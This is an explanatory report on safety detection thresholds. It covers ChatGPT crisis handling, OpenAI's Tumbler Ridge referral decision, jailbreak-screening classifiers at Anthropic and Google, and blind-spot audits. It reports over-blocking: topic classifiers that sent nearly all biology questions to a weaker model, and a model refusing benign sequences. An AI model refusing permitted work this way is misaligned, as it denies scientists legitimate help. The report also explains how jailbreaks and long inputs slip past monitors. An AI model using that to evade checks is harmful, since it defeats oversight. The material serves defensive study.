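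OpenAI chose the suicide cases in the automated test for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of real conversations about suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company also built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can exaggerate progress. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a set of cases selected partly because an old model failed them will include some that it failed by bad luck. A new model will tend to do well on those even if it is no better.

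Clinicians also disagree about what makes a good answer. When they rated the same responses, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A high automated score therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's definitions, which clinicians helped write, but not that nearly every clinician would approve of the answer.

These tests use conversations that OpenAI already knows to be dangerous, so they measure how well the model responds to such conversations, but not how many OpenAI fails to recognise in ordinary use. The estimated 65% improvement in actual use may have the same gap, since a conversation that the company's system never identified as sensitive would be missing from both the earlier and later figures.

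### Danger spread over many messages

Checking messages one at a time can miss danger that emerges gradually. A user might mention losing a job, later say that their family would manage without them, and the next day ask an ordinary practical question. Each message has many harmless explanations, and most people who write something similar are not in danger.

Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, so the prior odds are about 1 to 666, and that one user sends six messages, each four times as likely to come from someone at risk as from someone who is not. One such message raises the probability that the user is at risk to about 0.6%. A system that scores each message separately and acts only at 10% won't act on any of the six. If it combines them and treats them as independent evidence, the odds are multiplied by 4⁶, or 4,096, and the probability rises to about 86%.

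The real figure would be lower because messages from one person are not independent. Six remarks about the same bad week add much less evidence than six unrelated warning signs. A system also has to count reassuring evidence, or anyone who writes enough messages will eventually look dangerous. But a system that assesses every message separately cannot combine evidence across messages. Uber's test car had a similar weakness because it discarded an object's previous positions each time it reclassified the object.

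Models can also respond less reliably in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed these conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed to be stronger. The company later built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its October 2025 models responded reliably in more than 95% of them.

Danger is harder to detect across separate conversations, because a later one may contain no trace of the earlier warning. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

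| Type of test | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. If the figures are relative, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave a failure rate of 40% or 10%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which could make ChatGPT treat a later harmless question with suspicion. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, which suggests that such effects are usually small.

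These measures change what ChatGPT tells the user, but they do not determine when someone at the company should tell the police, which was the decision that mattered before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and then herself in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

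| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated detection | OpenAI's software flagged the account |
| Human review | Staff found a violation of the company's rules and considered telling the police |
| Ban | OpenAI closed the account |
| Referral | OpenAI did not contact the police, because it judged that the case fell below its threshold |
| Detection of returning users | OpenAI did not notice that she had a second account |

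Software had flagged the ChatGPT account of a school shooter in Canada for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, describes the conversations as scenarios involving gun violence. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the software flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated whether to contact the police.

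In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the standard for a referral. The classifier and the reviewers had both treated the account as dangerous enough to act on, but the referral threshold then worked as a second filter with a much stricter test.

The reviewers may have applied that test correctly, since the attack came eight months later and may well not have been imminent in June. But imminence is a poor criterion for deciding whether to tell the police about someone. A person can be dangerous long before choosing a date, and an early warning gives the police more time to assess the risk.

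The standard was also more likely to catch people who described their plans in detail. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that the earlier criteria relied heavily on those details. If people planning violence had an even chance of mentioning each detail, independently of the others, only one in eight would mention all three.

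Banning the shooter's account made later detection harder, because her new conversations would no longer appear under a name that OpenAI already associated with violence. CIPPIC reports that she went on using ChatGPT through other accounts. According to O'Leary, OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. A ban alone is a poor substitute for a referral, because the danger lies in what the person might do elsewhere.

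Whether a referral would have prevented the shooting is much less certain, and depends on what the messages contained, what else the police knew and what they could lawfully have done. But the police can combine a weak warning with information that a chatbot company does not have, such as earlier visits to a home or access to guns, so the messages could have been more useful to them than to OpenAI.

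### The argument over the threshold

The best argument for a high threshold for reporting users to the police is that most people who write about violence never commit any. They may be novelists, frightened or angry people, or teenagers trying to shock. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 banned accounts a year contain violent conversations and that one belongs to a future killer. Reporting them all would send the police 9,999 needless reports. If reporting the future killer had a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack, reporting every account would be worthwhile only if an attack did at least about 100,000 times as much harm as a needless report.

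The harm a report can do depends on how the police respond to it. A brief check of existing records might do very little harm to an innocent person, while an armed visit to the home of someone in distress could end in a death. The threshold for sharing information could therefore be lower than for a visit, provided that the police keep the two responses separate.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes forcing companies to lower their reporting thresholds. He distinguishes rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules that require a company to monitor what people tell the chatbot. He argues that monitoring rules encourage surveillance and could expose users to police investigations "or worse". The same logic would extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. Users who fear being reported might also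 stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, which would remove a chance to direct them to help.

Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He notes that the company identified and discussed the risk. This is a fair way to judge individual reviewers, but it doesn't protect people if the process itself misses a type of case. Reviewers who faithfully apply a rule that depends on a stated plan will keep missing people who don't state one.

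Canadian ministers were more critical. After meeting OpenAI's executives in February, Solomon said they had not presented "substantial new safety protocols", and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate if the company did not change. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

These positions partly overlap. Owen and Hayes criticised OpenAI's decision and urged the government to regulate chatbots, but treated mandatory reporting as a last resort because it requires surveillance. Geist wants companies to publish their referral standards and the number of reports they make each year, and would accept uniform standards if the companies' own prove too strict. Publishing the standards would at least let outsiders identify the cases that a threshold is likely to exclude before someone is killed.

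### Changes in policy and law

OpenAI told Solomon that under its revised criteria it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve how it detects banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, still reserves police notification for an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The main change is that reviewers can now infer that risk without a stated target, method or time. This removes one likely cause of the earlier miss, but how many more people OpenAI will report depends on how reviewers interpret "imminent".

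O'Leary dated the work with experts on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter of 26 February, so OpenAI may have adopted the criteria before the shooting. If it did, applying them to accounts it had already banned could have produced a referral in time. A company that loosens a filter should run it again on old cases, particularly when the danger can persist for months. According to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026), Solomon asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that reassessments had already begun. By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report on them, meadowlakeNOW (2026) reported.

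British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California over its failure to notify the police, according to a statement by Attorney General Niki Sharma carried in the Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). Days later, Sharma said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Liability would give companies a reason to report more cases, but if they are liable only for the cases they miss, they will also have a reason to report too many.

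The federal government introduced its own proposal on 10 June 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, contains two provisions relevant to these cases.

Section 51 requires a chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. This could help people who state their intentions, but the company still has to detect the statement. A user whose distress emerges only from many ambiguous messages may never express it clearly enough to trigger the duty.

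Section 58 would require a company to describe the criteria, "if any", that it uses to decide when to notify the police about a suspected risk of death or serious injury, and to give the number of notifications. It would not require the company to notify the police. These disclosures would meet much of Geist's demand for transparency, but the section does not specifically require the number of cases that staff considered and decided not to refer. Without that number, the commission would not know how many cases the second filter stopped, and could not distinguish a company that referred 50 of the 60 cases it considered from one that referred 50 of 5,000.

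The bill could still change. On 1 December, Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026) reported that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, was open to amendments. It also reported that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association feared platforms would suppress lawful speech to avoid fines. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that, as of 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

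## Classifiers that screen requests to language models

Developers of language models also screen conversations for people seeking help with serious crimes, such as making biological weapons. Here the danger lies in what the model might tell the user, so the system can withhold the answer, usually without human review. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but some people get around that training with techniques called jailbreaks. Several large developers therefore add a classifier that checks each exchange separately and can block it.

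Almost all users are harmless, and a chatbot that often refuses them is of little use. Developers therefore limit the share of ordinary requests that the classifier may wrongly refuse. For a given classifier, this limit also determines how many dangerous requests get through.

### From a written policy to a score

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described its method in some detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in plain language. Their rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The rules become a classifier in four steps:

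1. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests that fall on both sides of the line.
2. The same model writes harmless and harmful answers to them.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating and rewording them, and adds simulated jailbreaks.
4. Engineers add harmless material collected by contractors, then train the classifiers on the whole set.

One classifier scores the user's request. A second scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, by estimating the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If either score passes its threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

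This method lets a developer prepare for a dangerous use before anyone has attempted it, and update the classifier by rewriting the rules. It also means that most of the dangerous examples are invented.

### How the budget fixes the misses

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful refusals under set limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations and to wrongly refuse at most 5% of single questions.

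The measure d′, which describes how well a human searcher distinguishes targets from other objects, can show what such a limit costs. If the classifier's scores for harmless and dangerous requests each follow a bell curve of the same width, then

z(H) = d′ + z(F),

where H is the share of dangerous requests caught and F is the share of harmless requests refused. Once the developer fixes F, only a better classifier can raise H. Suppose d′ is 4 and 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous.

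| Refusal budget | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 92 | 8 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 76 | 24 |

Raising the limit on wrongful refusals from 0.05% to 0.5% of harmless requests stops 16 more dangerous requests, with about 2,800 more wrongful refusals for each one stopped. Raising it again to 5% stops only seven more, with about 65,000 more wrongful refusals for each. A classifier with a d′ of 5 would miss only about four dangerous requests even at the 0.05% limit.

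Elkan's cost rule would set the threshold by comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a refusal. With a refusal budget, a developer first decides how many refusals to allow and accepts the misses that result. A budget is easier to manage because the developer can count refusals but rarely learns of a miss.

Anthropic tuned an early prototype to resist attack and let it refuse a large share of requests, about 44% of traffic on the Claude website. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get around it, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

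A later version, trained only on the chemical-weapons rules, added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. When Anthropic used the same method with a different set of rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, so broader rules can also use up the budget.

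The 95% figure covers many forms of attack but only ten questions about chemical weapons. Sensitivity to other questions could be quite different. In the prototype test, the easiest question to get answered appeared in more than 30 successful reports, and the hardest appeared in only four.

### Two-stage screening

Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. The classifiers of 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Developers can save most of that money by using a cheap first check to clear most traffic and sending only the rest to a stronger classifier.

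When the first stage flags a request, the system "escalates it to a manager", in the words of Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, by sending it to a second check. The older system might have refused the request. Because a harmless request that the first stage flags usually still gets a normal answer after the second check, the first stage can have a low threshold.

But a dangerous request has to be caught twice. If the first stage refers 90% of dangerous requests, and the second stage blocks 95% of those it receives, the system catches

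0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

Of 1,000 dangerous requests, the first stage clears 100 and the second clears 45.

| | First stage refers | Second stage blocks | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Perfect second stage | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Better first stage | 99% | 95% | 94% |

Even a perfect second stage cannot catch the 100 dangerous requests that the first stage fails to pass on. Lowering the first threshold would pass on more of them, but it would also pass on more harmless traffic, which would raise the cost. Developers therefore need to test the first stage separately, because a test that sends dangerous requests straight to the stronger classifier would leave out the first stage's misses and give a figure of 95%.

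*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage successor to the 2025 system. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It monitors the exchange throughout the answer, so it can still refer a conversation to the second stage if it looked harmless at first. The second stage is a separate language model that reads the request and answer together, and the final score combines the outputs of both stages.

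Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

OpenAI's first stage has a simpler task. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's description of "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. This filter should refer a dangerous biology request to the second stage even if it reads like routine research, whereas a first stage that looks for signs of misuse might clear it. The drawback is that every harmless biology question also goes to the second stage.

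Cunningham and colleagues also compared four designs. They counted a serious weakness whenever a tester found a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, recalibrated | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
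| Two stages, no probe | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses much less compute, but it reduces refusals by less than it first appears. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The recalibrated version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%, and compared with that version the drop is about a third.

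The gain in security is also uncertain, because the last design's score is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 queries. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found three or four, and finding only one could be luck.

### Long inputs

Anthropic's comparison of different probes used about 7,000 recorded exchanges, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. Many models accept far longer inputs, such as all of a program's files. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether probes still work on inputs that long, focusing on requests for help with cyberattacks.

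Most of the probes learned only from shorter inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The test set included inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens. No prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, and the test prompts came from different sources.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
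| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Probe that Google selected | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The simple probe averages a score over every token, so a short dangerous passage in a long, mostly harmless input has little effect on the result. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but harmless tokens still diluted its score. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks but did almost as well as the selected probe on short prompts, so a test without long inputs would not have revealed the problem.

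Relying on the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but a few tokens in a long input are likely to score highly by chance. The probe that used this method caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which limits both missed attacks and false alarms.

That probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. Security professionals would therefore get far more false alarms than the average user.

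Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates, a single miss can still count for far more than a single false alarm when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, an extra percentage point of false alarms affects about 100,000 times as many requests as an extra percentage point of misses, so one miss counts as about 10,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

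They also tested a two-stage version in which the probe classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and refers uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases referred, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe misses a dangerous request only when it confidently classifies the request as harmless, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never checks those cases. The research informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

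### Balanced benchmarks and live traffic

Many classifier tests contain similar numbers of dangerous and harmless requests. These tests measure sensitivity efficiently, but they are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform when misuse is rare. For example, if a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, most of the requests it flags will be harmless when fewer than 1% of all requests are dangerous.

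| | Balanced test | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 9,999,900 |
| Correct alarms | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10 | About 100,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 0.1% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns, and only the base rate differs. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for this, but a test with 1,000 harmless requests cannot measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough. On average, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce one false alarm in every two such tests, and one with a rate of 0.2% would produce about two per test. The developer could hardly tell these classifiers apart from one test, yet in live traffic the second would refuse four times as many harmless users as the first.

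The harmless requests in a test may also be unrepresentative. Random traffic consists mostly of clearly harmless requests, while a set of difficult harmless questions exaggerates how often ordinary users are refused. A developer needs to test on both and report the results separately, as Kramár and colleagues did.

Test scores can also leave out the cases a model refuses to judge. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to screen 100 benign biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences. These refusals came from the model itself, not from a separate classifier's scores. The model's error rates exclude these 94 sequences, almost half the total.

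Shadow runs on live traffic can be used to measure a classifier's false alarms, because almost everything it flags is harmless. Finding the harmful requests it misses requires a separate check of the traffic it cleared.

### Dangerous requests that look routine

Developers have many harmless conversations to train classifiers on but very few real attempts to build a weapon, so their dangerous examples come from language models following written rules and from testers paid to attack the system. Both kinds of example reflect what someone thought a dangerous request would look like.

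A real harmful request could look quite different from the training examples. A trained biologist might ask about a single step of a procedure in ordinary laboratory language, without mentioning harm. Thousands of legitimate researchers ask similar questions, so a classifier could learn that such requests are harmless. A test set written from the same rules as the training examples would not reveal this weakness.

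How often this happens is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

Real cases can also be hard to label as harmful or legitimate. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company said it could not determine whether the research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026). If investigators cannot tell what someone intends from a set of conversations, a classifier reading one exchange is unlikely to do better. A developer can instead block a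 type of assistance regardless of the user's purpose, but this inevitably affects legitimate scientists.

### The dispute over blocked biology

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it kept its existing classifiers for harmful chemical and biological use and added new ones that respond to whole topics, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). When one of the new classifiers detects its topic, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At launch, almost all biology questions went to the less capable model.

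Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions affected by the safeguards at under 5% on average. For biologists, the share must have been far higher. Wrongful refusals can be concentrated in one field even when the overall rate is much lower. If 1% of requests concern biology and they receive all the wrongful refusals, an overall wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% means that 5% of biology requests are wrongly refused.

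The launch drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported users' complaints that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The people most affected included those best placed to use the model to develop treatments, so the filter also delays or prevents some medical research.

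Anthropic's case rests on the scale of the possible harm. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. According to the system card, the underlying model without safeguards could significantly help even well-resourced groups. The company judged that the model fell short of the threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also argued that beneficial and dangerous work can involve the same steps. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic added that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

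Under Elkan's rule, this is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, especially since a false alarm usually leads to a weaker answer rather than none. It is less persuasive for a scientist whose work depends on the stronger model, because the same person bears every false alarm. The argument from delay also justifies a broad filter only while the developer is working to narrow it.

Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. Better rules can reduce both false alarms and missed dangerous requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for its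 sensitivity before and after. The 85% fall therefore shows how much easier the model became to use, but not whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

Anthropic made a similar choice about cyberattacks with a later model, Fable 5.1. It kept a wide safety margin because the model had become more capable, but reduced false alarms below their level at Fable 5's launch. A wide margin makes sense for a more capable model because a miss does more harm when the model can give an attacker better help.

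When Anthropic expanded its support for research, it told scientists that Fable models have continued to block professional biology and drug-development questions. Its main remedy is a verification programme, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, through which life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities. If verified researchers are less likely than other users to seek a weapon, the same request is less likely to be dangerous when it comes from one of them, which justifies a higher threshold for blocking it.

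A credential is evidence of a person's job, but only indirect evidence of their intentions. The five cases that Anthropic reported in September all involved scientists. If verification switched off screening completely, it would act as a hard filter, because no later request could count against a verified user. Keeping the classifier on with a higher threshold for verified users would let researchers do more of their work, and the classifier could still block an answer when there was strong evidence of misuse.

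## Finding blind spots before deployment

Developers have to search for the dangers that a classifier or a radar filter lets through. One way to organise the search is to start from everything the system dismisses and work through six steps:

1. List every place where the system discards, delays, down-weights or silences an input, with the reason, an owner and a review date.
2. For each entry, ask which dangerous cases share the feature that the system dismisses.
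3. Build matched pairs of cases that differ only in whether they are dangerous.
4. Replay recorded data with the filter off and inspect every decision that changes.
5. Put seeded test cases through the complete system, including the backstop.
6. Run the system in shadow mode and sample what it discards.

The evidence supports individual steps more than the sequence as a whole. A radar filter that drops slow-moving objects is the example throughout.

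### Listing what the system dismisses

Brühl, Glönkler and colleagues (2025), in *SAFERad*, describe a speed filter for automated parking. It takes each radar point (a single detected echo), corrects its speed for the car's own motion, and drops the point if the result is below 0.5 metres per second. According to *MmWave Radar and Vision Fusion for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), filtering by speed reduces the effect of stationary objects such as trees and bridges. An entry for the filter might look like this:

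| | Speed filter |
|---|---|
| What it discards | Radar points slower than 0.5 m/s along the line of sight |
| Reason | Trees, bridges and walls cause false alarms |
| Evidence that can override it | None |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of radar processing |
| Review date | In six months, or sooner if the radar or the car's top speed changes |

The third row shows that this is a hard filter. The last two rows help stop a temporary filter from becoming permanent, as happened on Guam.

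The list also needs an entry for each trained model, because a learned base rate does not appear as a line of code. Each entry should describe the inputs that were common and harmless in the model's training data.

### Asking which dangers share the feature

The 2021 review suggests using speed to exclude objects that are neither vehicles nor pedestrians. This assumes that vehicles and pedestrians move, so the filter could hide a stopped truck or a person standing in the road.

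A less obvious one is a person walking across the road. Radar measures speed only along the line of sight. If someone walks at right angles to the car's direction of travel, the radar measures

v_measured = v_walk × sin φ,

where φ is the angle between straight ahead and the pedestrian. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the measured speed is below 0.5 whenever the pedestrian is within about 21 degrees of straight ahead. At a distance of 20 metres, that covers more than seven metres on either side, so the filter could discard echoes from the person's body all the way across the lane. Swinging arms and legs move faster and may still get through, but a team that described the filter as removing "stationary objects" might never think to check.

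Carmakers have a standard for this kind of analysis, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022), which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The older ISO 26262 series deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. A speed filter that discards a stopped truck is working as intended, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448.

Engineers following the standard identify triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that can set off a hazard. For the speed filter, one such condition would be a truck that stopped before the radar could track it. ISO also names "heuristics used for fusion", or rules of thumb for combining sensors, as a possible source of hazardous behaviour. One example could be Tesla's rule that the radar and camera must agree before the car brakes.

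Engineers then change the design or restrict its use, and test the hazardous scenarios they know about. They also have to evaluate the remaining risk from scenarios that nobody has identified, and monitor incidents after the cars go on sale. This process is sound, but a team could follow it carefully and still leave the crossing pedestrian out of its analysis if no one worked through the geometry.

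### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is two cases that are as alike as possible, except that one is dangerous. The system passes only if it acts on the dangerous case and leaves the harmless one alone, so a car that always brakes or never brakes fails every pair.

For the speed filter, a natural pair of test cases is a truck stopped in the car's lane and the same truck parked on the shoulder. The filter discards both, so the car fails the pair unless another sensor detects the truck.

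Ordinary recordings contain very few dangerous cases to build pairs from. In 92 kilometres of real driving from *RadarScenes* (2021), a public collection of radar recordings, Brühl and colleagues found no moment when the car was about to injure a pedestrian or cyclist.

They therefore kept the recorded radar echoes and redrew the car's planned path so that it led to a pedestrian or cyclist who had been safe on the real path. The redrawn path stayed within the limits of how sharply a car can turn and accelerate. This worked in 109 of the 158 recordings and produced 187,106 radar points from people in danger on the redrawn paths.

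These pairs test whether a system takes the car's path into account, but not whether it can tell a person from a post, because both halves contain the same person. Each redrawn path also applies only to a single moment, since the radar would have recorded different echoes if the car had turned. To test a whole approach, the team would have to stage it on a track or simulate it.

### Replaying recordings with the filter off

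In a filter-off replay, engineers run the same recording through the system with and without the filter, and people inspect every decision that changes. Suppose that with the speed filter off, the system decides to brake 600 more times in 1,000 hours of recordings. In 590 cases the cause is a sign, a bridge or a car parked beside the road, and in ten it is an obstacle that the driver had to steer around. Those ten obstacles reveal the filter's blind spot, but deleting the filter would also make the car brake needlessly in the other 590 cases.

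Brühl and colleagues made a similar comparison for a different filter, which removes weak echoes because they are often noise. Even the mildest setting removed about 53% of the points from people in danger, and the strictest removed 99%.

They then lifted the filter for a few measurements around any point that the car was likely to hit at a harmful speed. At the mildest setting, this reduced the loss from 53% to 15%, but the software grouped 78% more points into possible objects. The labels in the recordings do not separate noise from real stationary objects, so it is unclear how many of the extra groups would cause false alarms.

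These figures are for weak echoes at parking speeds, and a speed filter on a highway could lose far more or far less. They also count points, and one person can produce many of them. The audit compares decisions because losing half the points does not mean missing half the people.

Switching off a filter can also improve average performance. *Simple-BEV* (2022) describes a neural network that maps the vehicles around a car using cameras and radar. The public data set it used comes with a filter for false radar echoes, which may also remove some real ones. With the filter off, the overlap between the mapped and actual vehicles rose from 53.7% to 55.7%. This result is a reason not to assume that a filter helps, but a higher average is only weak evidence that the network missed fewer dangerous vehicles.

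A replay needs raw data, because it cannot restore echoes that the radar discarded before recording. If a later part of the system learned from filtered data, engineers may also have to retrain it to make the comparison fair. The recording also continues at the car's original speed even if the replayed system brakes, so only the first changed decision in each encounter is reliable.

### Seeding the complete system

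Seeded test cases show whether the complete system detects a known danger. Test flights after the Guam crash revealed an area where alerts were silenced, which a review of the settings had missed. Airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images for a similar purpose, and ISO 21448 lists injecting potential triggering conditions as a way to test cars.

To test the speed filter, engineers could insert recorded echoes of a stopped truck into data from ordinary drives. The echoes would have to go in before the filter, because adding them after it would test only the later stages. Engineers would also need to place a soft dummy truck on a test track and use a driver who does not expect it, since the system relies on the driver to step in when it fails.

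The results should show which part of the system detected each truck. If the software misses all 20 trucks but an alert driver brakes for 19 of them, the complete system scores 95%. That score would fall sharply if the driver were distracted.

Seeding can also reveal that a safeguard is not running at all. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built on language models that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Before relying on a new check, the operators deliberately caused the problem it was meant to catch. When one of these tests raised no alarm, they discovered that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months while reporting no problems.

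### Shadow mode and discarded inputs

Shadow mode extends the audit to live inputs. A manufacturer could let the filtered software control the brakes while an unfiltered version records when it would have braked. Staff would review the cases where the two versions disagreed and a sample of discarded echoes that neither version would have braked for.

The team can find more dangers in this sample by concentrating on echoes from inside the car's lane and on those recorded just before the driver braked hard. It should still draw some at random, because the targeted sample reflects the team's existing ideas about where the danger lies.

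People who build a detector usually want it to succeed, so they should decide how to judge a shadow test before seeing the results. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) did this for a detector that looks for errors disguised as plausible content in the same assistant's output. The first shadow run exposed a systematic false alarm. After a correction, the detector ran for 26 days without another.

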